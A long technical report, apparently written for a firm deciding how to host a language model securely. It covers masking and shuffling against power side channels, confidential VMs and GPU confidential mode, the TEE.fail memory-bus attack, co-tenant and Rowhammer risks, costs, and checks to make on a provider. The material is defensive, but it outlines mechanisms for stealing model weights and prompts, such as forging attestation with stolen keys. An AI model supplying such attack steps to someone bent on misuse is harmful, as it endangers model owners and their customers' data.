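Masking splits every secret-dependent calculation into random parts. To multiply an input of 9 by a weight of 7, the chip might split 9 into 4 and 5, compute 28 and 35, and add them only at the end. It picks a new random split each time. The attacker can't predict either product, so measurements of one part no longer correlate with the attacker's predictions. An attacker can still recover the weight by combining measurements of both parts, but this takes many more traces.

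Masking doubles the number of multiplications, and activation functions such as ReLU are harder to mask because they aren't linear. A masked accelerator that Dubey and colleagues built on an FPGA in 2020 took 2.8 times as long per inference as an unmasked one and used 2.3 times the chip area. That overhead would rarely be practical for a whole network on a battery-powered camera.

Shuffling randomizes the order of independent calculations. If a layer has 30 neurons, the multiplication the attacker wants is at the expected moment in only one trace out of 30. The correlation falls by a factor of 30, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of about 900. At 200 traces per minute, an attack that originally needed 1,000 traces would take 75 hours instead of five minutes. But an attacker who adds up the power over all 30 possible moments can reduce the increase to a factor of about 30,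 and the time to two and a half hours.

Brosch and colleagues, who tested shuffling in 2022, describe its overhead on a microcontroller as low, though it does need good random numbers. Shuffling protects large layers much better than small ones, and it suits chips that calculate in sequence.

Horvath and colleagues suggest a simpler change for GPUs running networks with 16-bit weights. The program can start each neuron's sum with the bias instead of zero. An attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of candidates from 65,536 to 4.3 billion. The change should add almost no running time, but they haven't measured its effect.

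### Protecting an Edge TPU without changing it

Owners of an Edge TPU can't add masking or ordinary shuffling, because the chip has a fixed set of operations and no way to choose between instructions. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that the developer train several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same accuracy. The device then picks one version of each layer at random for every inference. Three versions of each of ten layers give 59,049 combinations.

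The chip computes every version of a convolutional layer in random order, because it can't skip the unused ones. It then multiplies the result of the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, and adds them up. Resistance to attack reportedly grows with the square of the number of versions, while model size and running time grow in proportion to the number. Four versions would therefore require about four times the work and provide 16 times the resistance.

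They tested the defence with a standard statistical test that compares traces from fixed and random inputs, where a score above 4.5 indicates a leak. When the versions of each layer were very different, the score stayed below 4.5 for most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. A low score means that the test found no leak with that many traces. An attacker can collect more, and needs to recover only one working version of each layer. If an attack on the unprotected network took 300,000 traces, 16 times as many would be 4.8 million, which is still fewer than Horvath and colleagues collected in ten days.

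The defence also assumes that the attacker already knows the layer settings, so it doesn't prevent the attack in *TPUXtract*. The defence makes most sense for a small network with valuable weights on devices that customers already have.

### When a probe is worth the trouble

A thief with a device will usually try to copy the model file first. If the file isn't encrypted, or if a debugging port gives access to memory, the thief can get the model without measuring power use or emissions. Gupta and colleagues also cite an attack that recovered a model from a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, by freezing its memory chips so that they kept their contents. Manufacturers should encrypt stored models, lock debugging ports and keep weights out of exposed memory chips before they spend money on masking.

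Limiting the number of inferences helps only on devices that rarely run their model. A camera that processes 30 images per second gives an attacker 300,000 traces in under three hours and 20 million in about eight days. A door lock that allows one attempt per second would take three and a half days to produce 300,000 traces and nearly eight months to produce 20 million.

A probe poses little risk to the firm in the example as long as its model stays in a data centre, because a technician with physical access could copy the weights from memory much faster. If the firm also sells a small version for phones or cameras, it should assume that a determined buyer can eventually extract that version's weights. It can keep the most valuable layers on its own servers, but the product then needs a network connection and responds more slowly.

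## Confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs

In all three of the firm's designs, the machine's operator can read the customers' prompts in main memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key the operator can't obtain and signs evidence of which software is running. The firm checks this evidence before handing over its weights.

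The protection slows a small language model by roughly 5% to 10% on a CPU. On a GPU, measured losses range from about 1% to 39%, depending largely on the serving software. Researchers disclosed a serious gap in the protection in October 2025. Someone who can attach a cheap device to a server's memory can steal the keys that the evidence depends on.

### What the processor keeps from its operator

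Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. For the firm, these would be the cloud provider, the chip's manufacturer and the firm itself.

Intel's SGX protects a single process, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. All three encrypt data as it leaves the CPU for the memory chips, using keys that stay inside the CPU. The data is unencrypted only in the CPU's caches and registers, where the program works on it.

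Encryption alone isn't enough, because a hypervisor could try to make the CPU decrypt the data for it. The CPU therefore also checks where each memory request comes from. It blocks the hypervisor from the VM's private pages and prevents it from swapping one page for another undetected. The hypervisor still decides when the VM runs and can shut it down at any time, so a TEE doesn't protect availability.

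Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, would remove the need to trust the chip. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) cites slowdowns of up to 10,000 times, which makes it too slow for a language model.

### From start-up to the model's key

The firm can safely upload encrypted weights to any server. Handing over the key is harder, because a dishonest operator could start an ordinary VM and claim that it is protected. Remote attestation lets the firm check this claim. On a CPU-only server with TDX, it works roughly like this:

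1. The firm uploads its VM image and the encrypted weights, and keeps the decryption key on its own key server.
2. The provider starts the image as a confidential VM. The CPU chooses a memory key and records hashes, which are short fingerprints, of the software it loads.
3. A program in the VM creates a new pair of encryption keys and requests a signed report, called a quote. The quote contains the hashes, the CPU's firmware version, a fingerprint of the VM's public key and a random number from the key server.
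4. The key server checks that the signature leads back to Intel, that the hashes match the firm's image and that the firmware is up to date.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model's key with the VM's public key. The VM decrypts it and loads the weights into protected memory.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old quote, and the public key's fingerprint stops them from forwarding a quote from one VM and receiving the model's key in another.

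A hash identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the image contains a vulnerable version of Triton, attestation will confirm that version, and a remote client can still exploit the vulnerability. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, also warn that protecting inference doesn't automatically protect the storage and other services around it. For example, customers' encrypted connections have to end inside the confidential VM, because if the provider's load balancer decrypts them first, the operator can read the prompts.

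### What a GPU adds

A GPU has its own firmware and memory, which the CPU's TEE doesn't cover. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the provider switches the mode on and resets the card, and the driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, then establishes a secret session key with the GPU's firmware. Programs can use the GPU only after attestation succeeds, and the GPU's state is wiped before the VM shuts down.

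The firm's key server now needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each GPU signs its report with a private key that NVIDIA builds in at the factory. NVIDIA's online service can check this report together with the CPU's. NVIDIA also provides a local verifier for the GPU's report.

The GPU can't read the VM's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts each piece of data and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory the host can see. The GPU then fetches and decrypts the data. Commands are encrypted too. The encryption method, AES-GCM, uses a counter so that identical messages look different each time, and adds a tag that reveals any change. An operator can't successfully resend an old message either, because the receiver's counter has moved on.

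Inside the card, Hopper relies on access control. According to ACM Queue, firewalls block the CPU and other GPUs from a protected region of memory, where the GPU can work at full speed. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM, so someone who managed to tap that memory inside the chip's package could read the weights.

Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell adds HBM encryption, but NVIDIA's documents don't clearly confirm this. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for GPU memory in passing, but don't specify the GPU generation or the type of memory. A buyer who needs encrypted HBM should ask for written confirmation.

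| | Hopper | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Data between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | The same, or encrypted by the PCIe hardware if the CPU and software support it |
| Data between GPUs over NVLink | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| Memory on the card | Access control, no encryption | Access control; encryption unconfirmed |

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, one VM gets all eight GPUs and the switches between them, so no other tenant can use the unencrypted links. NVIDIA says attestation also covers the switches in this mode. For its newer Vera Rubin systems, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across 72 GPUs.

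All the modes in the 2025 white paper assign whole GPUs to one VM. Design C fits this arrangement, but design B does not, because it uses a GPU slice in a container.

### Who has to be trusted

The designs differ in how much software could betray the firm's data:

| Design | Software the firm must trust | Chip manufacturers it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM | Everything in the VM, plus the hypervisor and the host's system | CPU (and GPU, if used) |
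| SGX | The serving program and a small support layer | Intel |
| TDX or SEV-SNP | Everything in the VM, including its Linux kernel, plus the CPU's security firmware | Intel or AMD |
| Confidential VM with a GPU | The same, plus NVIDIA's driver and GPU firmware | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA |

SGX requires users to trust the least software, but Wang and Oswald caution against comparing TEEs by the amount of code alone. SGX is harder to use than TDX. Chrapek and colleagues ran their model on Gramine, a layer that handles its system calls, and found that a call Gramine handled incompletely could slow the program considerably. TDX runs an ordinary Linux system, but its users have to set up disk encryption themselves.

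The provider also belongs in the last three rows unless the firm checks the evidence itself or chooses a verifier independent of the provider.

### Slowdowns on a CPU

Chrapek and colleagues, who received hardware from Intel, tested Llama2 on Intel servers. On a single processor, the 7-billion-weight model ran 5% to 6% slower in SGX and 6% to 11% slower in TDX than on the same machine without virtualization. Running it in an ordinary VM slowed it by 2% to 5%, so TDX itself added 3% to 7%.

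Larger batches reduce the throughput loss because they depend less on memory speed. With 16-bit weights, TDX reduced throughput by 7% to 10% in small batches and by 4% to 7% in batches of around 512. Very long inputs raise the loss again because the KV cache grows.

Model size affects the slowdown mainly when the model no longer fits in one processor's memory. When the researchers used two processors, TDX's performance loss rose to between 12% and 24%. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processors, and TDX ignored instructions to keep data near the cores that use it. SGX became up to 230% slower. The 70-billion-weight model needed two processors and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read.

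Switching off the AMX matrix unit can slow a model much more than running it in a TEE does. In these tests, latency with 8-bit weights rose by as much as 1,700% without AMX, because the software had no good alternative routine. An operator who wants to switch off AMX to hide its wake-up delay should first measure the effect on speed.

### Slowdowns on a GPU

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, compared B200 cards with the protection on and off in the same server. With the protection on, arithmetic hardly slowed down, but starting a kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 because the command had to pass through the encrypted channel.

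In one test with vLLM, the CPU sent about 185 such commands for each decoding step, which lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds and cut throughput by a third. The added 2.3 milliseconds are fixed, so a larger batch with a 20-millisecond step would lose only about a tenth of its throughput. A CUDA graph reduces the number of commands by bundling many kernels into one command. When an entire step ran as one graph in a test program, the protected version took only 4% longer than the unprotected one.

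The other large slowdown comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Serving software normally does this while the GPU starts on the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait. On unmodified SGLang, this reduced the throughput of Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of the firm's, by 34% to 39%. With patched software, a 72-billion-weight model typically lost about 1%.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses than Chrapek and colleagues did on the same type of GPU. It reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but these are percentages of the slower, protected speed. As percentages of normal speed, the losses are 15% and 17%. The first token also took 22% longer with the smaller model and 28% longer with the larger one. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the causes, so the difference between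 the two studies may come from the software, the load or the cloud platform.

| Hardware and study | Model | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Chrapek and colleagues) | Llama2, 7 billion weights | Various | 4–8% |
| H100 (Wang and colleagues) | Mistral, 7 billion | 10 new requests per second | 15% |
| H100 (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3, 30 billion | 5 new requests per second | 17% |
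| B200, unmodified SGLang (Asad and Grunseid) | Qwen3, 8 billion | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| B200, patched SGLang (Asad and Grunseid) | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 32 | 1.2% (median), 6.5% at worst |
| Four B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 | 3–4% |
| B300 (NVIDIA) | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% |

The software changes from row to row, so these results don't isolate the effect of model size. NVIDIA's headline claim of up to 98% of normal performance is near the best of its own measurements.

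With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink adds overhead that better software can't fully remove. It reduced the bandwidth for direct copies by 11% to 18%. MiniMax's performance fell by about 14% when it produced only 256 tokens per answer, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data during prefill, which takes up a larger share of the total time when answers are short.

Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copying to the GPU at 3.5 to 10 GB per second, so loading the firm's 16 GB of weights would take about two to five seconds. That speed hardly matters at start-up, but it would be a severe problem for a model that keeps some weights in host memory and copies them to the GPU for every token.

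For a small service, a protected CPU may be cheaper. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that, at 2025 cloud prices, Llama2 7B cost up to twice as much per token on a confidential H100 as on a CPU with TDX. The CPU's advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, or with longer inputs.

### What encryption doesn't hide

A TEE encrypts data in memory but doesn't hide the timing of the program that uses it, so cache attacks can still work and AMX's wake-up delay remains visible. The operator can measure these signals more easily than a co-tenant can, because the operator decides which programs share a core and when each one runs.

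Manufacturers commonly leave such side channels outside their TEEs' guarantees and expect software to avoid them. NVIDIA's confidential mode closes some of them by disabling performance counters and the debugging port, and by stopping the server's management controller from reaching tenants' data. But the white paper doesn't discuss timing attacks on caches or on the encrypted transfers.

Those transfers pass through bounce buffers that the host can watch. Since the CPU and GPU exchange data for each decoding step, an operator should be able to estimate an answer's length without decrypting anything, at least when the server handles one request at a time. The defences from earlier sections, such as reading a whole table instead of one row, still help inside a TEE.

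### A device on the memory bus

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the memory encryption itself. It uses an interposer, a device that sits between the CPU and a memory module and records the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer works with DDR5 memory and costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary parts.

The recorded data are encrypted, but the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The encryption on the link to the GPU avoids this by using a counter, but keeping one for every block of a server's memory would take extra space and slow down each access.

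If a memory location can hold only "yes" or "no", only two ciphertexts will ever appear there, and an observer who learns which is which can read the value without the key. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the result as a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext. Such a dictionary is useful only for data with few possible values. A block of model weights has far too many, but some cryptographic programs process a secret key in small pieces, from which an attacker can reconstruct the key.

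The researchers extracted keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature didn't prevent this, because it hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory bus. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can also steal attestation keys, which are far more valuable than one customer's secrets.

An operator with a stolen attestation key can run the firm's image in an unprotected VM and sign a false quote containing the expected hashes. The firm's key server accepts the quote and releases the model's decryption key, and the operator reads the weights and prompts from ordinary memory. If the firm accepts quotes from any genuine Intel machine, the operator may be able to use a key stolen from another machine, without attaching an interposer to the server running the VM.

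This undermines the GPU's protection as well. Even a genuine GPU report shows only that a real GPU in confidential mode has a secure session with a driver. The CPU provides the evidence that this driver runs in a protected VM. If that evidence is false, the operator can read the session key in the driver's memory and decrypt all traffic between the VM and the GPU, without attacking the GPU itself.

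Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Both Chrapek et al. and Asad and Grunseid ran their tests on processors from these families. Intel still considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

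NVIDIA's white paper, from two months earlier, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but lists protection against interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as a goal. NVIDIA depends on the CPU manufacturers to protect DDR memory, and they exclude interposer attacks from their threat models. A customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper would therefore expect protection that the complete system doesn't provide.

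The firm can reduce the risk by accepting quotes only from machines that the provider has registered as its own. This blocks quotes signed with a key stolen from a server elsewhere, but it doesn't stop the provider's own technicians from attaching an interposer.

### Which attackers remain

| Attacker | What a TEE prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Remote client | Almost nothing | Exploiting the serving program, probing a shared prompt cache |
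| Co-tenant | Reading the model's memory after taking over the host | Timing attacks on shared hardware |
| Operator without physical access | Reading or changing protected memory, copying the decrypted weights | Timing attacks, shutting the service down |
| Person holding the machine | Reading data from removed memory modules or a tapped PCIe link | TEE.fail, power and electromagnetic measurements |

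A confidential VM would help the firm most if an outsider broke into the host. An attacker who escaped from a container through a flaw like NVIDIAScape would control the server but find the prompts and weights encrypted in memory. The same applies to a dishonest administrator working remotely.

Attestation isn't enough if the firm's main fear is the provider, or a government that can order the provider to open a server. The firm would then have to run the model on hardware in its own building, or at least in a data centre where it controls who can reach the machines.

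## Choosing a configuration and checking it

The firm can choose a CPU-only container on a shared server (A), a container with a slice of a shared GPU (B), a VM with a whole GPU (C), or a dedicated GPU server, which no other customer uses at the same time (D). D is the best choice if keeping the prompts secret matters most, and B is the best if cost does. Each choice depends on a fact about the provider that the firm has to find out first.

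### Who can reach what

The table ranks the exposures by how many people could realistically use them. "Production" means someone has shown the problem on a live commercial service or public site. "Laboratory" means researchers have shown it on test machines, and "plausible" means nobody has shown it in this setting.

| Attacker | Shared resource | What the attacker could learn or change | Designs | Evidence |
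|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote client | Serving program, such as Triton | Weights and prompts | All | Laboratory |
| Remote client | Prompt cache shared between customers | Whether someone sent a guessed text | All | Production |
| Observer of a customer's connection | Packet sizes and timing | Topic of a conversation | All | Production |
| Author of a downloaded model file | Serving process | Weights and prompts | All | Production |
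| Co-tenant | Host kernel and container software | Everything on the host | A, B | Production, for similar escapes |
| Co-tenant | NVIDIA Container Toolkit and the host's GPU driver | Everything on the host | B | Laboratory |
| Co-tenant | Memory chips of a shared GDDR6 card | Weights and prompts, then the host | B | Laboratory |
| Co-tenant | MIG's common counters and driver | Which model is running, roughly how much text | B | Laboratory |
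| Co-tenant | Last-level cache | Layer sizes (A only); text, if the attacker has the model file | A, B, C | Laboratory; plausible for C |
| Co-tenant on the same core | Level-1 cache, AMX unit (A only) | Topic of an answer, when the model is busy | A, B, C | Laboratory; plausible for C |
| Co-tenant | Main memory chips | Kernel data or weights | A, B, C | Laboratory |
| Co-tenant | Hypervisor | Anything in main memory | C | Production, on older Intel processors |
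| Co-tenant | Host memory controller | Length of answers | B, C | Plausible, because this model fits on the card |
| Next or previous customer | GPU memory, device firmware | Leftover weights; altered firmware | B, C, D if rented | Laboratory for memory, production for firmware |
| Operator's staff | Host system and main memory | Everything | A, B, C; D if the provider administers it | No attack needed |
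| Person at the machine | Memory bus | Encryption keys, then everything | All | Laboratory |

C is the safer design, even though it appears in twelve rows and A in only ten. In A, one flaw in the host's kernel could let any neighbour take over the whole server. The closest equivalent in C is the attack on the hypervisor, which took experts 15 hours on processors the firm can avoid. Some rows are also easier for the firm to remove than others. Reserving whole cores eliminates the same-core row, but no setting makes a shared kernel safe.

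Groups low in the table can still do considerable harm. The operator's staff are near the bottom because there are few of them, but they can read the prompts without any special skill.

### If secrecy comes first

The firm should choose D and install the operating system itself. This removes every co-tenant, including any who might use unpublished attacks. It also leaves the provider without an administrator account, although the provider's staff could still tamper with the server's management chip or attach a device to the memory.

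The drawback is the price. If the provider's dedicated servers all have eight GPUs, the firm pays for eight to run a model that fits on one.

If the provider insists on administering the machine, C becomes the better choice, provided that the firm's VM is confidential and the GPU's protection is switched on. Some providers keep an account on dedicated servers for monitoring and repairs, and anyone who controls that account can read every prompt. With C set up this way, strangers may use the same CPU, but a remote administrator can't read the prompts in memory.

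Confidential mode doesn't also make it safe to share the card. Lin and colleagues say it is unknown whether their bit-flip attack, GPUBreach, works with that mode on.

### If cost comes first

The firm should choose B, with a MIG slice of an HBM card and each customer's container in its own VM. Half a card costs about half the price of a whole one, and the known timing attacks on MIG reveal little that matters to this firm.

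HBM is the safer choice of memory against Rowhammer, but it may not be enough. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* cites a report that GPUThor's later steps could still work on an A100, which has HBM, if someone first found usable bit flips there.

If all the containers share the host's kernel, the firm should rent a whole card in a VM instead. Suppose a whole card costs \$2 an hour, or \$17,520 a year, so half a card saves \$8,760. If losing the weights would cost the firm \$1 million, the saving is worthwhile only if sharing adds less than this much to the yearly risk of losing them:

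$$\frac{8{,}760}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Nobody can measure the real risk that precisely. But the Container Toolkit alone had five published flaws in 22 months, so an estimate below 0.9% would be hard to defend for a server where strangers can start their own images. Putting a VM around each customer makes such an estimate believable, because an attacker then also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the GPU's manager program.

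The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that a configuration is safe. One day after the NVIDIAScape flaw became public, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found no exploitation of it but rated its possible impact as total (GCVE, *CVE-2025-23266*, 2025).

If the firm has very little traffic, it may not need a GPU. A CPU that performs one trillion operations per second takes 16 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt and about 10.5 seconds to generate a 200-token answer. Handling one such request at a time, the server could complete at most about 3,200 a day. AMX would shorten the prompt processing considerably. If the CPU is fast enough and a CPU server costs less than a slice, the firm can use A, preferably in a VM.

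### The order of decisions

1. **Decide who may share what.** The firm should list the kernel, the CPU cores, the GPU, the memory controller and the machine, and write down who else may use each one. In the low-cost case, it might accept strangers on the same machine and the same GPU, but not in the same kernel.
2. **Choose the wall that enforces this.** The options are a container, a VM, a confidential VM or a separate machine.
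3. **Choose the platform.** The size of the model and the amount of traffic decide between a CPU and a GPU. If the answer is a GPU, the firm has to return to step 2, because the toolkit and driver can weaken a wall that was adequate for a CPU.
4. **Switch on protections for whatever is still shared.**

Starting with step 4 wastes money. For example, a firm might turn off SMT to keep other tenants off its cores, then later move to a dedicated machine that has no other tenants.

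### What the protections cost

| Protection | What it mainly addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| VM instead of a container | Escapes through the kernel or toolkit | 2–5% of speed on a CPU, up to 2% on a GPU |
| Whole GPU instead of half | Neighbours on the card | About twice the price |
| Dedicated machine | All co-tenants | The price of everything the firm leaves idle |
| Confidential VM | Host takeover, remote administrators | 6–11% of speed on one CPU, about 1–39% on a GPU |
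| Reserved cores | Attacks from the same core | The price of those cores when idle |
| SMT off | Level-1 cache attacks | 25–35% of speed by an older estimate, probably much less for a GPU server's host |
| ECC on a GDDR6 card | Most bit flips | 6.25% of memory and up to 10% of speed |
| IOMMU on | Device access to other tenants' memory | Very little |
| Private memory for the weights | Embedding-table attack | 17% longer loading |
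| Separate prompt caches | Guessing another customer's prompt | 131 MB and one prefill per customer, for 1,000 common tokens |
| Erasing a GPU between customers | Leftover data | 24 milliseconds on an H100, plus a restart |
| Driver updates | Published flaws | Sometimes a reboot |

The most expensive measures reserve hardware for exclusive use. The IOMMU, private memory, separate caches and updates are cheap enough to use everywhere.

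ECC makes sense even on a GDDR6 card that nobody else uses, unless the firm trusts everything it installs. The Next Web points out that a downloaded model or software package may contain hostile code, and such code runs on the firm's own GPU.

### Checks and signs of failure

| Question | What the customer can check | Sign of failure | What only the provider can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can neighbours use the same core? | The container's list of allowed cores, or the VM's steal time | All cores allowed, or steal time above zero | Whether it reserves cores |
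| Can they use the same GPU? | Card model, MIG mode, speed at different hours | A card without MIG, or large changes in speed | How it divides the card, and whether each customer has a VM |
| Can they use the same memory controller? | Nothing useful | None visible | Where it places each customer's memory |
| Is SMT off? | Only on a dedicated machine | Linux reports SMT as active | The host's setting, or use of core scheduling |
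| Is ECC on? | The GPU's setting and error counts | ECC off, or a rising count | The setting for main memory |
| Is the IOMMU on? | Only on a dedicated machine | No IOMMU groups, or devices that bypass it | That it restricts every device |
| Is the software up to date? | The driver version | A version the vendor lists as vulnerable | Versions of the toolkit, hypervisor and firmware |
| Does the provider clear the GPU? | Whether the firm's own test data survives | The test data reappears | How it clears memory and checks firmware |
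| Does anyone verify the attestation? | The key server's response to false evidence | The server releases the key | Which machines belong to it |

Steal time is the time a virtual CPU spends waiting while the hypervisor runs something else. A value above zero means that the core isn't reserved. A value of zero doesn't prove that it is, because another tenant can share the core through SMT without causing steal time. Inside a VM, Linux can't determine the host's SMT state, and reports it as unknown for some processor flaws.

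The GPU memory a container shows doesn't reliably indicate a hardware partition. VG and PS describe HAMi-core, a program that intercepts calls to the GPU and reports the container's limit instead of the card's full capacity. A container that shows 20 GB may therefore be sharing a whole card by taking turns with other containers. The card's model is better evidence, since the L4 and A6000 don't support MIG partitioning.

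With the provider's permission, the firm can also rent two slices of one card and run three tests from *GPU-Virt-Bench*:

- It writes a pattern into memory from one slice and looks for it from the other.
- It causes an error in one and checks that the other keeps running.
- It measures the speed of one while the other is idle and then while it is busy. A drop from 48 to 36 tokens per second would be a loss of 25%, far more than a proper partition should allow.

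The benchmark's MIG figures are simulated from specifications, and VG and PS developed one of the products they compare. The tests are useful, but the published scores are a poor standard for judging a provider.

A speed test can't reveal an attacker who is timing the host's memory. In one test by Song and colleagues, the victim generated 3.06 tokens per second whether or not the attacker was measuring it. The firm has to ask the provider about memory controllers, though the answer matters less if it keeps all the weights on the card.

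To test whether the provider clears GPU memory between rentals, the firm can fill a card's memory with a recognisable pattern, end the rental, and look for the pattern if it gets the same card again. It can identify the card by its serial number. Not finding the pattern is only weak evidence that the provider clears the memory, because the firm's own driver may have cleared it before the firm looked.

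The firm can check attestation without relying on the provider by requesting the model's key twice, first from a slightly altered image and then with an old quote. The key server should refuse both requests. If it grants either one, nobody is verifying the attestation that the service offers.

### Error counts and the IOMMU

NVIDIA's 2025 advice to turn ECC on is out of date. Its August 2026 notice, as summarised by OSG (2026), recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre cards where more assurance is needed, and watching for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced memory rows.

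The GPUThor researchers also advise treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress, according to The Next Web. A daily check would be too slow. The Next Web reports that an attack that once took 21.9 hours now takes 1.1 minutes. That time is probably for a card with ECC off, which has no corrected errors to count. Usable flips are much rarer with ECC on, so an automatic alert is more likely to come in time.

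Lin and colleagues assumed an active IOMMU and still gained root access on an A6000, so NVIDIA's claim that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host is more optimistic than the evidence supports. The driver exploit in the earlier GPUBreach attack worked on versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. A newer driver may have fixed the flaw, but the firm shouldn't assume so unless NVIDIA's bulletin confirms it.

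On a dedicated machine, the firm also has to check that the IOMMU is translating addresses for the host's own devices, not just that it is on. In Linux's passthrough mode, which administrators often choose for speed, the IOMMU is on but those devices bypass its address translation.

Providers that rent out shared GDDR6 cards should finish these checks before 15 November 2026, when the researchers plan to publish their attack code.

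### Versions and bulletins

Red Hat offers no adequate workaround for the Container Toolkit flaw of July 2026, so the firm should require version 1.19.1 or later. The flaw also affects NVIDIA's GPU Operator up to version 26.3.1, according to OffSeq, a vulnerability tracker. OffSeq lists no fixed version of the toolkit, although Red Hat already ships one, so the firm should check tracker entries with the vendor.

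A scanner that searches for CVE numbers will miss problems that don't have one, such as GPUThor. OSG notes that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix GPUThor, so the firm has to compare the card's model and memory type with the notice. Even then, the status of the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti is unclear, because both have GDDR6 memory but NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that either is vulnerable. A cautious firm would refuse to share these cards.

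Public agencies publish short notices that are easier to follow than a vendor's full list. A week after the August notice about Triton, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) covered other NVIDIA products, including the DGX Spark desktop computer and network-management software. The firm probably uses none of these, but it needs a list of everything it has installed to be sure. Checking new notices against that list once a week would take a few minutes.

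### Getting answers from the provider

The firm should send the provider the questions in the last column of the table and ask for written, dated answers. The answers should be specific, such as a toolkit version or a statement that each customer's containers run in a separate VM; "industry-standard isolation" is too vague. An independent auditor's report is better evidence than the provider's own answers, as long as it covers the type of server the firm will use.

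The contract should also require the provider to announce changes, because a provider can turn SMT back on or move a customer to a different type of card without the customer noticing. If the provider won't answer a question, the firm should assume the less favourable answer and design for it.
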